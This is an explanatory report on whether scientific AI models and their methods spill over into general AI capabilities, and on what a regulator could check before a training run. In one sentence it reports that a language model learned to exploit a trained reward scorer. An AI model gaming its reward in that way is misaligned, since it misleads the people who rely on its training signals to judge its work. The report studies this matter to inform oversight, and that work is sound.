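*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares how 59 models internally represent the same molecules, materials and proteins. Each model represents a structure as a long list of numbers. The paper checks whether structures with similar lists in one model also have similar lists in another.

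The models' internal descriptions often matched, even when the models took in very different data. Descriptions from models that read molecules as text (ethanol is written CCO) matched to some extent those from models that read the positions of atoms. Large language models given molecules in the same notation also showed some similarity. The more accurately a materials model predicted energy, the more closely its internal description matched that of UMA, the most accurate model in the comparison.

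Every input in the comparison was a molecule, a material or a protein, so the results don't show that all these models are approaching one general understanding of the world, or that training any of them advances it. Two models can group molecules by similarity in exactly the same way even if only one of them can write software. The results also don't show that training in one field improved performance in another, because the researchers compared finished models.

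Their other main finding suggests that the models are narrow. Most of the atom-based models had been trained on materials, so a database of molecules was unlike their training data. Nearly all the models produced much the same description of these molecules, and it contained little information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models are still limited by their training data. A model that performs poorly on molecules after training on crystals is unlikely to have learned much that would help with law or planning.

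### From proteins to English

A more direct test is to train a model on proteins, then teach it English tasks and see whether the protein training helped. Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, pre-trained several copies of a 110-million-parameter model, each on a different kind of data including proteins. They then fine-tuned each copy on eight English tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

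| Pre-training data | Average score on the English tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Amino acid sequences | 0.55 |
| Program code | 0.56 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 |
| Nested symbols without meaning | 0.66 |
| Kannada, a language of southern India | 0.67 |
| English | 0.72 |

Pre-training on proteins helped less than pre-training on random tokens. Its gain of 0.01 over no pre-training came from a single task. On the other seven tasks, the protein-trained model did slightly worse on average than the model with no pre-training.

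Chiang and Lee considered whether the protein model did poorly because of its small alphabet. Proteins use about 20 amino acids, while the English tasks use nearly 30,000 tokens, so most of the model's vocabulary went untrained. Limiting the nested symbols to 50 tokens cut their score from 0.66 to 0.54. When the researchers copied what the model had learned about those 50 tokens to the rest of the vocabulary, the score recovered to 0.62. The same change did not help the protein model, so the problem lay in the protein data itself.

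Training on the nested symbols worked almost as well as training on Kannada. The program that generated them used a stack, as did the abstract task that later helped small language models answer questions in several steps. A follow-up, *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2021), found that the benefit came from how tokens depend on one another, and that longer-range dependencies helped more. Proteins also have long-range dependencies, because amino acids far apart in the chain can touch once it folds. A small model may not have learned them from 36 million tokens, about a twenty-thousandth of ESM3's training data. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence about current protein models, though it is good evidence about small ones.

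*Can linguists better understand DNA?* (2024) describes two small GPT-2 models, one trained on 10 gigabytes of English and the other on the same English plus 10 gigabytes each of DNA and protein sequences. The researchers fine-tuned both to judge whether English sentences have similar meanings, then tested them on DNA. The model that had already seen DNA generally did better. This shows that a skill learned in English can carry over to DNA, but it doesn't show whether the DNA improved the model's English, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

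Evidence of transfer from language to science goes back to at least 2021, when Lu and colleagues found that models trained on language could be adapted to images and protein folding (cited in Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*). This may explain why a chemistry laboratory would want to start from a language model, but it is not evidence about whether training on chemistry then improves the model's language abilities.

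In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues trained language models first on 164 million tokens of data that looks rather like a physical simulation, and then on ordinary text. They generated the data as 12-by-12 grids in which every cell has one of ten states, and a rule sets each cell's next state from the cells around it.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters and, after the grids, trained on 98 billion tokens of text. The grids lowered its perplexity by about 6 percent, and it matched the final result of a model without them after just over 60 percent as much training. On another collection of text, starting with grids worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. The stack task had barely changed perplexity. The effects on reasoning were less even. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, the share of primary-school mathematics problems solved at least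 once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5.

Simulations of heat, weather or crystals also consist of cells or atoms that affect their neighbours, so some scientific data might have a similar benefit. But Lee and colleagues used a new random rule for every sequence, which forced the model to work out the rule from what it had seen so far. The materials in a database all follow the same laws of physics, so a model can learn those laws once and never practise working out a new rule.

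Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a modern scientific model's training helps it learn language. For Evo 2, a researcher could continue training the model on English, train a randomly initialised copy on the same English, and compare the two. This test would make much less sense for AlphaFold or UMA, whose parameters process atoms in space and can't easily serve as the starting point for a chatbot, although training them could still produce a method that helps general models.

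### Retraining a language model in one science

Ether0's base model, Mistral-Small, was already general, so the regulator has to find out whether the chemistry training added to its general capabilities.

There is some reason to think the chemistry training might have improved the model's general capabilities. Narayanan and colleagues counted how often the model checked its work, backtracked, set itself subgoals or worked backwards from the goal. These habits became more common during reinforcement learning on some tasks, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula. Habits of this kind seem to carry over from mathematics to other subjects.

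Other evidence suggests that little carried over. The announcement *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model learned to design molecules but does poorly on ChemBench, a standardised chemistry test, and struggles to recall common names for compounds. Its written reasoning also became stranger during training, mixing languages and inventing words such as "reductamol".

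The main results for ether0 all concern chemistry problems, so they can't show whether the training changed its general abilities. A general exam would also be hard to give, because FutureHouse advises users to ask ether0 only questions whose answer is a molecule. If it answered a history question with a molecule, that wouldn't show whether it had forgotten the history. The chemistry training has therefore made ether0, a language model, almost as hard to test for general abilities as Evo 2.

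Researchers have tested the general capabilities of several retrained biology models, with mostly negative results. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*MemSFT*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 chat models on 500,000 questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. Before and after this training, they tested the models on competition mathematics, instruction following and three sets of exam questions.

They also tried two gentler methods. LoRA freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. MemSFT, their own method, leaves the language model untouched and trains a separate model, called a memory, on the biology. For each token of the answer, a small network called a router chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the system combines the two predictions:

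combined probability = (1 − λ) × language model's probability + λ × memory's probability

In one geoscience answer, λ averaged 0.99 for numbers and 0.20 for function words, so the memory supplied the scientific values and the language model supplied most of the prose.

| Model | Biology score, before and after full fine-tuning | General average: change after full fine-tuning | Change after LoRA | Change with separate memory |
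|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.1 → 37.3 | −13.5 | −17.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 → 41.2 | −31.4 | −9.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 → 43.8 | −25.6 | −3.7 | −0.1 |

Full fine-tuning made every model far better at biology and far worse at nearly everything else. The same thing happened in geoscience, where training on 30,000 examples of inferring underground rock layers from surface waves cut the average score on general tests by 22 to 25 points.

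These losses probably exaggerate how much ability disappeared. Full fine-tuning on biology cut the 14-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 96.4 to 31.2, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score, after training on the same questions, fell only from 95.5 to 85.2. The larger model is unlikely to have forgotten so much more mathematics than the smaller one. A change in how the model answers could account for much of the drop, as in the experiments with mathematics training. Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute part of it to the format of the biology data, which is very different from ordinary instructions.

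A large loss of general ability doesn't make a model narrow, either. After its biology training, the 8-billion-parameter model still solved 85 percent of the competition mathematics problems and correctly answered 75 percent of the exam questions in one broad collection.

In the system with the separate memory, training the memory on biology raised scores on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages, by 2.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The gains were exactly the same with a memory trained on geoscience and, for the larger model, with one trained on law. They must have come from something that all these systems had in common, perhaps the general instructions used to train the router. A regulator who saw only the biology results might wrongly conclude that biology had improved the models' general knowledge.

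By the usual formula, full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model on biology took about 7.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. So a run far below that threshold can change a model's general scores by 30 points. The scores fell here, but the experiments with long mathematical solutions show that a small amount of fine-tuning can also raise them.

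Further training in a specialist field need not reduce general scores. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports on eight language models that received further pre-training on clinical text. The researchers then used model merging, which blends the parameters of two models, and tested the merged models in German on general knowledge, science questions, mathematics and everyday scenes. All eight at least matched the average score of the model they started from, and several slightly beat it. The researchers did not rule out merging as the cause of these gains, so the gains cannot be credited to the clinical text.

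At the other extreme, some developers include scientific data in a general model's training from the beginning. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model whose pre-training data included more than 2.5 trillion scientific tokens, and reports that its general reasoning was among the best of any open model at the time. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes its successor, which leads on several benchmarks for chemistry, materials and biology. The successor also scores 93.1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 86.6 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects.

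Both reports describe a general model that is also good at science, so a regulator shouldn't exempt a model like this just because they call it a "scientific multimodal foundation model". To find out how much the scientific data contributed to its reasoning, the developers would have to train a second model with ordinary text in place of that data.

### Connecting a scientific model to a language model

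Laboratories can also give a language model access to a scientific model's internal description of a protein or genome. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built more than 100 such systems for *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, using Evo 2 for DNA, ESM3 for proteins and TranscriptFormer for gene activity in cells.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Evo 2 also produces lists of numbers as it reads DNA, but they have a different length and meaning. A small trainable layer, the projection, converts one kind into the other. In its simplest form, this is a multiplication:

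input to the language model = projection matrix × output of the scientific model

If the scientific model describes a stretch of DNA with 1,000 numbers and the language model uses 2,000 for each token, the projection needs a matrix of 2 million numbers, which is tiny compared with either model. The language model receives the converted lists alongside the user's question, as if they were extra words. Fesser and colleagues kept the scientific models frozen and trained the projection and the language model. *BioVERSE* (2025) describes a similar system for cells, proteins and small molecules that works with any language model able to accept such lists directly.

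The combined system is hard to classify because it joins a genome model that can't process ordinary language to a language model that can discuss almost any subject. Training doesn't change the genome model, so any gain in general ability would be in the language model.

Fesser and colleagues tested their systems on unfamiliar biology. In one task, the system is given a normal and a mutated stretch of DNA, along with text about the gene, and predicts the resulting disease. As the smaller model was trained to imitate more worked answers, its accuracy on familiar biological pathways rose from about 68 to 90 percent. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at about 73 percent early in training and later fell back to 68. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on unfamiliar pathways by about 5 points. If more imitation can make a model worse at neighbouring parts of biology, the biological knowledge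 it teaches is unlikely to transfer to more distant fields. Reasoning habits might still transfer, but the tests covered only biology.

Some of these systems also hardly use their scientific component. Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested six biological reasoning models in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* One was BioReason, which combines Evo 2 with text about genes and pathways. When the researchers shuffled the DNA, BioReason's accuracy at predicting diseases stayed at 84.7 percent. When they combined the DNA from one case with the text from another, its answer matched the text 97.9 percent of the time. A related system, BioReason-Pro, made almost no use of ESM3's output.

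A simple statistical model could predict the right answers from the same lists of numbers, so Evo 2 and ESM3 had supplied useful information, but the language models mostly relied on the text instead. The BioReason versions in these tests came from Fesser and colleagues' earlier study, and across 42 of them, higher accuracy did not mean greater use of the DNA. So at least some of the progress in that study came from a language model getting better at using written descriptions of genes.

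Other systems did depend on their biological input. ChatNT, which connects a DNA model to a language model, identified one kind of boundary between the parts of a gene with 98.8 percent accuracy, but with shuffled DNA it scored 50.2 percent, about what guessing would give. ChatNT and BioReason have similar designs, but on these tasks ChatNT works as a DNA model that people can question in English, while BioReason is closer to a language model on its own. A regulator who exempted BioReason because it contains a genome model would be relying on a part that contributed almost nothing to its accuracy.

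Neither of these studies set out to measure abilities outside biology, but Liu and colleagues did so for a similar system. They taught a 9-billion-parameter language model to write a protein's shape in codes like ESM3's, using information from an earlier protein model, ESM2. They trained separate versions on eight sets of codes and tested seven of the versions on 350 MMLU-Pro questions.

The base model got 77.4 percent right. Adding the new codes to its vocabulary without any training did not change the score on any question, which rules out the larger vocabulary as a cause of the later drops. After training, the seven versions scored between 72.6 and 76.3 percent, each getting between 4 and 17 fewer questions right than the base model. The smaller drops could easily be due to chance, and because all seven comparisons use the same base score, they are weaker evidence than seven independent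 comparisons.

These losses are much smaller than the ones from biology fine-tuning in Qwen3. Liu and colleagues included general text in their training data, which probably helped. Wang, Shi and colleagues also found that mixing in general instructions reduced forgetting with LoRA. The versions' average reasoning on the exam questions still shrank, from 661 tokens to between 331 and 379. This happened with every set of codes, so Liu and colleagues attribute it to the way they trained the models. They would have needed a control run with the same general text and no proteins to separate the effect of the protein data from that of the other training.

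None of this was apparent from the training loss on general text, which differed by only 0.003 among the seven versions, while their exam scores differed by 3.7 points.

The language model was also a poor choice for predicting a protein's shape. Liu and colleagues scored predictions from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. Their best version scored 0.66. ESMFold, a specialist model that starts from the same ESM2 information but calculates atom positions directly, scored 0.87 and did better on 96 percent of the proteins. A laboratory that wants only protein shapes therefore has a good scientific reason to choose the narrower model, regardless of the law.

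## Methods that pass from narrow projects to general models

A protein model that can't process English can still help a company build a better chatbot if the company reuses the training algorithm, data collection procedure or chip software developed for the protein model. Testing the protein model would not reveal this method spillover, because the gain appears in a different model.

### From translation to language models

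The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, began as a system for machine translation. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Many earlier translation systems used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. By the end of a long sentence, the summary may have lost much of the beginning. In a transformer, a token can draw directly on other tokens through a calculation called attention:

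output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ ÷ √d) × V

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, stops the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. In "the bank of the river", the token "bank" might give a large weight to "river", which helps the model choose the right translation. The formula is not specific to translation, and the same calculation works on program code or amino acids.

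The transformer research needed very little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that all the models in the transformer paper took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would require approval. The team trained each model on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

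*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a transformer needs 7.2 times less training compute than the older designs to reach a given level of performance, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the results of 230 language models, 103 of them transformers. With a saving of 7.2 times, a developer training at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match an older design trained with 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

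### From mathematics to a general reasoning model

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at the Chinese company DeepSeek to build a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The project produced a data collection method and the GRPO algorithm.

To find mathematical text on the web, Shao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 500,000 pages from an existing mathematics collection and 500,000 ordinary web pages. They ran it over 40 billion pages and kept those it ranked as most mathematical. They then looked for websites where it had picked more than a tenth of the pages, marked the mathematical parts of those sites by hand, and retrained the classifier with the pages it had missed. Four rounds produced 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. They point out that the procedure would also work for other subjects, such as programming. If a chemistry laboratory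 improved the procedure to find chemistry pages, the improvement could also help anyone collecting text on other subjects.

GRPO began as a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computing power. Developers already used PPO widely to fine-tune language models. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and training then favours answers that earn more than predicted. GRPO removes the second model. When GRPO was used to train DeepSeekMath, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and their average reward served as the prediction. This is the group average in the formula for an answer's advantage.

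GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on how far one training step can profitably move the model:

ratio = token's new probability ÷ its old probability

token's contribution = the smaller of ratio × advantage and limited ratio × advantage

The limited ratio must stay within a set distance of 1, such as between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token belongs to an answer with an advantage of 1.7, and its probability has risen by half, making the ratio 1.5. The token contributes 1.2 × 1.7, or about 2.0, instead of 1.5 × 1.7, or about 2.6, and raising its probability further does not increase its contribution. A separate penalty, based on KL divergence, discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

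Dividing by the standard deviation in the advantage formula raises a right answer's advantage most when few answers are right. If only one of 64 answers is right, its advantage is about 7.9, whereas if half are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later version, Dr. GRPO, that removes this division to reduce bias. None of these calculations requires the questions to be mathematical.

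In DeepSeekMath, GRPO raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, using about 144,000 questions. If the model went through the questions once and every answer reached the maximum length, this stage took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including generating the answers, scoring them and training the model. That is well below the treaty's approval threshold, but the earlier mathematical pre-training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP and would have needed approval.

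Less than a year later, DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a general reasoning model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the work from DeepSeek's reports, the developers first applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3, their large general base model, without giving it worked answers to imitate. DeepSeekMath had used a trained model to score answers, but the R1 team used fixed rules for accuracy and format because they found that a model could learn to exploit a trained scorer. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages.

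*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, describes the four stages of R1's training. The model first imitated a small set of worked answers, then practised reasoning with GRPO. It next imitated about 800,000 selected examples that included other kinds of task, and finally went through GRPO again with added rewards for helpfulness and safety. By then, GRPO, an algorithm from a mathematics project, was shaping how a general assistant behaved. FutureHouse later used GRPO for ether0, so the algorithm also passed from general models back to a narrow one.

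### From combustion chemistry to language models

A less obvious case began with simulations of burning fuel. These simulations repeatedly calculate the rates of many chemical reactions, so researchers want them to run fast on graphics chips. *KinetiX* (2024), which describes a newer program of this kind, credits Bauer and colleagues with Singe, a tool that turns a description of combustion chemistry into fast code for Nvidia chips. Singe, which dates from 2014, used a technique called warp specialization.

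A warp is a group of 32 threads that a chip runs together. Programmers usually give every warp the same program and different data, so each one fetches its data and then calculates. With warp specialization, some warps only fetch data while others only calculate, so the chip can do both at once and spends less time waiting.

DeepSeek used the technique to train DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which cites the Singe paper, some warps sent data to other machines, others forwarded it between chips in the same machine, and others received it, so training could continue while the data moved.

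Warp specialization also speeds up attention. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) measured their attention software at 661 trillion operations a second with the technique and 570 trillion without it, a 16 percent gain. *Sim-FA* (2026) notes that the next version, FlashAttention-4, keeps the design on newer chips.

The combustion project built on an existing technique. NVIDIA Research lists Bauer as the main author of both Singe and CudaDMA, an earlier general-purpose library that used warp specialization to move data within graphics chips. Shah and colleagues cite CudaDMA, not Singe. Language-model developers might have found the technique without the combustion project. Even so, DeepSeek's citation is direct evidence that software from a narrow scientific project contributed to the training of a leading general model.

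### A method that stayed with proteins

Some methods are so specific to their subject that developers of general models have no use for them. One is invariant point attention, a component of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021. It gives each amino acid a position and orientation in space, then uses distances between points attached to the amino acids, along with the usual queries and keys, to determine which amino acids should influence one another. Those distances stay the same if the whole protein turns or moves, so the model doesn't have to learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

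A word in a sentence has no orientation in space, so this calculation has no obvious use in a language model. ESMFold, another protein model, reuses the component. The component is not among the 36 pre-training innovations that Barnett traced in two leading general models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

AlphaFold 2 also used methods that are less specific to proteins. DeepMind trained the model partly on the model's own confident predictions for proteins of unknown structure, and developers can train image or text models the same way. A regulator would have to judge each method separately, because one project can include some that could spread to general models and others that almost certainly won't.

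### How much computing a new method needs

Barnett's catalogue shows how small the experiments behind important methods can be. It gives the total computing in the paper that introduced each innovation and, where possible, the speed of the hardware. Counting the entries gives these results:

| Limit | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP in total | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² FLOP in total | 24 of 36 |
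| 10²⁴ FLOP in total | 36 of 36 |
| Eight H100s | 13 of the 23 with a hardware figure |
| Sixteen H100s | 15 of the 23 with a hardware figure |

Scher cites Barnett's estimate that a cap of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations. That estimate depends on leaving out the 13 innovations with no hardware figure. The share possible under the cap would have been 36 percent if all 13 needed more than eight H100s and 72 percent if none did. The FLOP totals are more reliable, because every entry has either a number or a note that the amount was negligible.

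Two thirds of the innovations therefore took less total computing than the draft treaty allows for a single training run without approval. The treaty also lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of the size Barnett considered.

These figures omit failed experiments and most later tests in larger models, so the developers used more computing than the figures show. But researchers under a cap would be more careful with their computing, and might have managed with less. The catalogue covers only pre-training, which excludes GRPO. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computing, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap would then block much more research.

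A small experiment can also understate a method's value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to estimate a difference of about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated only 7.2 times, partly because their statistical model allows little growth in the transformer's advantage with scale.

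A developer who wants to know whether a method will help a frontier model may therefore have to test it in a large model, which inspectors would find more easily than a small experiment. But most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same benefit at every scale they tried, so small experiments would have been enough to measure them fairly well. Most of these gains were less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement, so a regulator who multiplied the claimed benefits of many small methods would overestimate the danger.

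### Predicting spillover before a project starts

A reviewer who knew who the applicants were and what GRPO replaced could have predicted fairly easily that it would be used in general models. It needed less computing power than the algorithm it replaced, which developers of general models already used, and DeepSeek was building such models itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists at least eight of DeepSeekMath's eleven authors as core contributors.

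The size of the method's effect was much harder to predict. A reviewer in early 2024 would have seen it raise a small model's score on a mathematics test by about five points. R1 also needed a far larger base model and a different kind of reward, and its developers tried two other approaches that failed.

Similarly, the transformer's inventors also tested it on analysing English grammar, so a reviewer could have guessed that it would be useful for other language tasks. But Ho and colleagues note that older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a reviewer who ran a few small tests might have concluded that the new design hardly mattered.

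A reviewer in 2014 probably could not have predicted that warp specialization would help train large language models. Nobody was training such models on thousands of chips then, and DeepSeek used the technique ten years later. The reviewer could have said only that faster code for graphics chips might help anything that runs on them, and the same could be said of much scientific software.

These cases make prediction look easier than it is, because they all come from looking back at successes. Barnett started with methods used in two leading models and traced them to their origins. Estimating how often a regulator's warnings would be right would also require counting the methods that looked equally useful but never spread.

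### How much research a rule would restrict

A rule against every method that could improve general models would cover a large part of machine learning. Of Barnett's 36 innovations, 16 help developers use chips more efficiently or divide training among many of them, which people training large weather or protein models also need to do. Another entry, AdamW, is an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Researchers use it for many kinds of neural network, so a biologist who improved it would also improve a tool for training chatbots.

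A narrower rule could target only large gains, as the draft treaty does with "significantly" and "dramatically". Findings by Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for this. Of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88 percent to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A regulator who stopped only changes that important could leave most research alone.

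The benefits of both changes depend on scale, so the regulator would have the least evidence about the methods that matter most. Testing those methods in a large experiment could itself advance general AI. If the regulator restricted a method only after somebody had proved its value at scale, it would avoid many wrong restrictions, but the method might already be public by then.

The danger from a published method also depends on how many people are still trying to build more capable general models. Scher informally estimates that criminalizing frontier research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If so, fewer developers would be looking for useful ideas in chemistry or biology papers, and spillover would do less harm. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement.

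## Judging a project before it is trained

Before training starts, a regulator has no model to test and must rely on what the developer declares, which could include the compute, the data, the base model, the training method, the type of output and the purpose. The MIRI draft treaty would require much of this in advance. For any run above 10²² FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute, and officials could refuse a run if they didn't get enough access to the data.

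Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, advised a California working group on how to choose facts like these. They recommended facts that are easy for outsiders to measure and check, closely related to the risk, and hard to game. The facts should also let developers know whether a rule applies to them, and should stay accurate as technology changes. None of the six facts meets all these standards.

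### Compute

Weil and colleagues call compute an excellent first filter because developers can usually tell which side of a threshold they are on, and bigger training runs mostly produce more capable models. They note that some specialised models are exceptions, and a science exemption is meant for those models.

LIMO, the model that learned to reason at length from a few hundred mathematics problems, shows how much a compute threshold can miss. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter chat model on 800 worked solutions (817 in their first version). Each solution was shorter than 16,384 tokens, and the model went through the set 15 times. The training therefore used at most:

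800 × 16,384 × 15 ≈ 197 million tokens

6 × 32 billion × 197 million ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

LIMO's training used about 260 times less compute than the treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach that threshold. At that speed, the cluster would finish LIMO's training in about 40 minutes. Anyone can download the data and training settings from the project's software page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). In Ye and colleagues' own tests, this training raised the model's score on the science questions in GPQA from 48.0 to 70.7 percent.

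A new model the size of the largest ESM3 would need a carve-out from the treaty's ban, although nobody has shown that ESM3 can do anything outside biology. A regulator who looked only at compute would wrongly exempt LIMO and probably wrongly restrict ESM3.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. To catch LIMO, the regulator would have to review every run above about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smallest ESM3 model used about 170 times that much compute, so the regulator would also have to review many harmless scientific models.

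The figure for LIMO also leaves out most of the computing behind it. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and ran a 7-billion-parameter model on them to discard the easy ones. If there were 20 million problems and the model generated 1,000 tokens for each, this step alone took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, seven times as much as the training. The solutions used to train LIMO came from stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about 100,000 times as much as LIMO. The treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so none of this would count towards LIMO's total.

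Weil and colleagues warn that some rules may have to cover distilled models to be effective. A regulator could add the teacher model's compute to the student's. That would put LIMO far above the ban's compute limit, but it would also put ether0, which also learned from R1's answers, far above it, as well as any other project that used even a few answers from a large model.

### Type of data

A developer can also declare what the training data is about. Ye and colleagues' experiments show how little this may reveal, because they trained the same base model on three sets of data:

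| Training data | Examples | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0 |
| LIMO: mathematics | 800 | 70.7 |
| NuminaMath: mathematics | 100,000 | 25.8 |
| OpenThoughts: mathematics, science, programming and puzzles | 114,000 | 42.9 |

A rule that treated broad data as more suspicious would have flagged OpenThoughts and passed LIMO. LIMO and NuminaMath would have had the same description, although one raised the score and the other lowered it to about the level of guessing. (Some of that drop may come from the format of the answers.)

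Even two solutions to the same problem can have different effects on a model trained on them. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five quality levels by how well they explained and checked their steps. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 percentage points higher on competition mathematics than the one trained on the worst.

An inspector could look for these features with the formula that Ye and colleagues used to choose their 800 solutions. It scores each solution on its length and on how often it uses words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Applied to chemistry data, it could identify examples that are likely to teach a model to reason at length. A developer could easily evade it by changing the wording, so it would work better for finding honest mistakes than for detecting deliberate evasion.

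Scher suggests that an agreement could limit code to 5 percent of the training tokens and require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research. The aim is to prevent models from automating AI research. Scher offers the 5 percent figure as an example, without evidence that it is the right level.

The evidence on code only modestly supports the limit where general capabilities are concerned. The largest gain Petty and colleagues found was 14.7 points, in translating sentences into logical notation, when code went from none of the data to all of it. If gains rose in proportion to the share of code, 5 percent code would add about 0.7 points. But the experiments on code mostly compared much larger shares, and the stack task shows that even a very small amount of data containing no code can have a lasting effect on reasoning.

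Five percent of the training data can also be a lot of code. A 10-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 17 trillion tokens, so 5% would be about 830 billion tokens of code, more than 50 times as much as Ma and colleagues used.

The rule would have to specify what the 5 percent is a share of. If the total includes the base model's pre-training, a laboratory could fine-tune on nothing but code and stay under the limit. LIMO's 197 million tokens would be 0.002 percent of the total if its base model had learned from 10 trillion. If the limit applies to each training stage separately, it would restrict a laboratory that fine-tunes a model to write scripts for its robots. Under either version, the base model would keep what it had already learned from code.

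Distillation weakens the limit further, because a student model can pick up programming skills from its teacher even when all the training questions are about mathematics. To catch this, the regulator would need to know which models produced or graded the training answers. Scher mentions limiting the amount of AI-generated data or restricting which models can produce it. Restricting the models is more practical. In reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, so a strict limit on the amount of AI-generated text would ban the method.

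### Checking a claim about training data

If the laboratory declares that it will train on 200 billion tokens of chemistry, an inspector can read a sample of the files, but also needs to know that the laboratory trained the model on those files and nothing else. Repeating the whole run would confirm this but take as much computation as the original.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper check. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The inspector then relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen:

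memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on the passage

If a model has an average loss of 3.0 on unseen chemistry text and a loss of 2.8 on a declared passage, its memorisation of that passage is 0.2. This figure should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped that data or made up the checkpoint. Checking 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

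To make a false account harder to construct, the developer has to derive the model's random starting values and the order of the data from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset. A hash is a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. A developer who altered one file would get different starting values and a different data order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

In tests on a 124-million-parameter model, the check could detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data in a segment of training. Undeclared additions are harder to find, because an inspector can't test whether the model memorised a passage without knowing that the passage exists. The inspector can repeat a segment of training to see whether the result matches the next checkpoint, but that takes a lot of computation and works only if the inspector chooses the right segment. Choi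 and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

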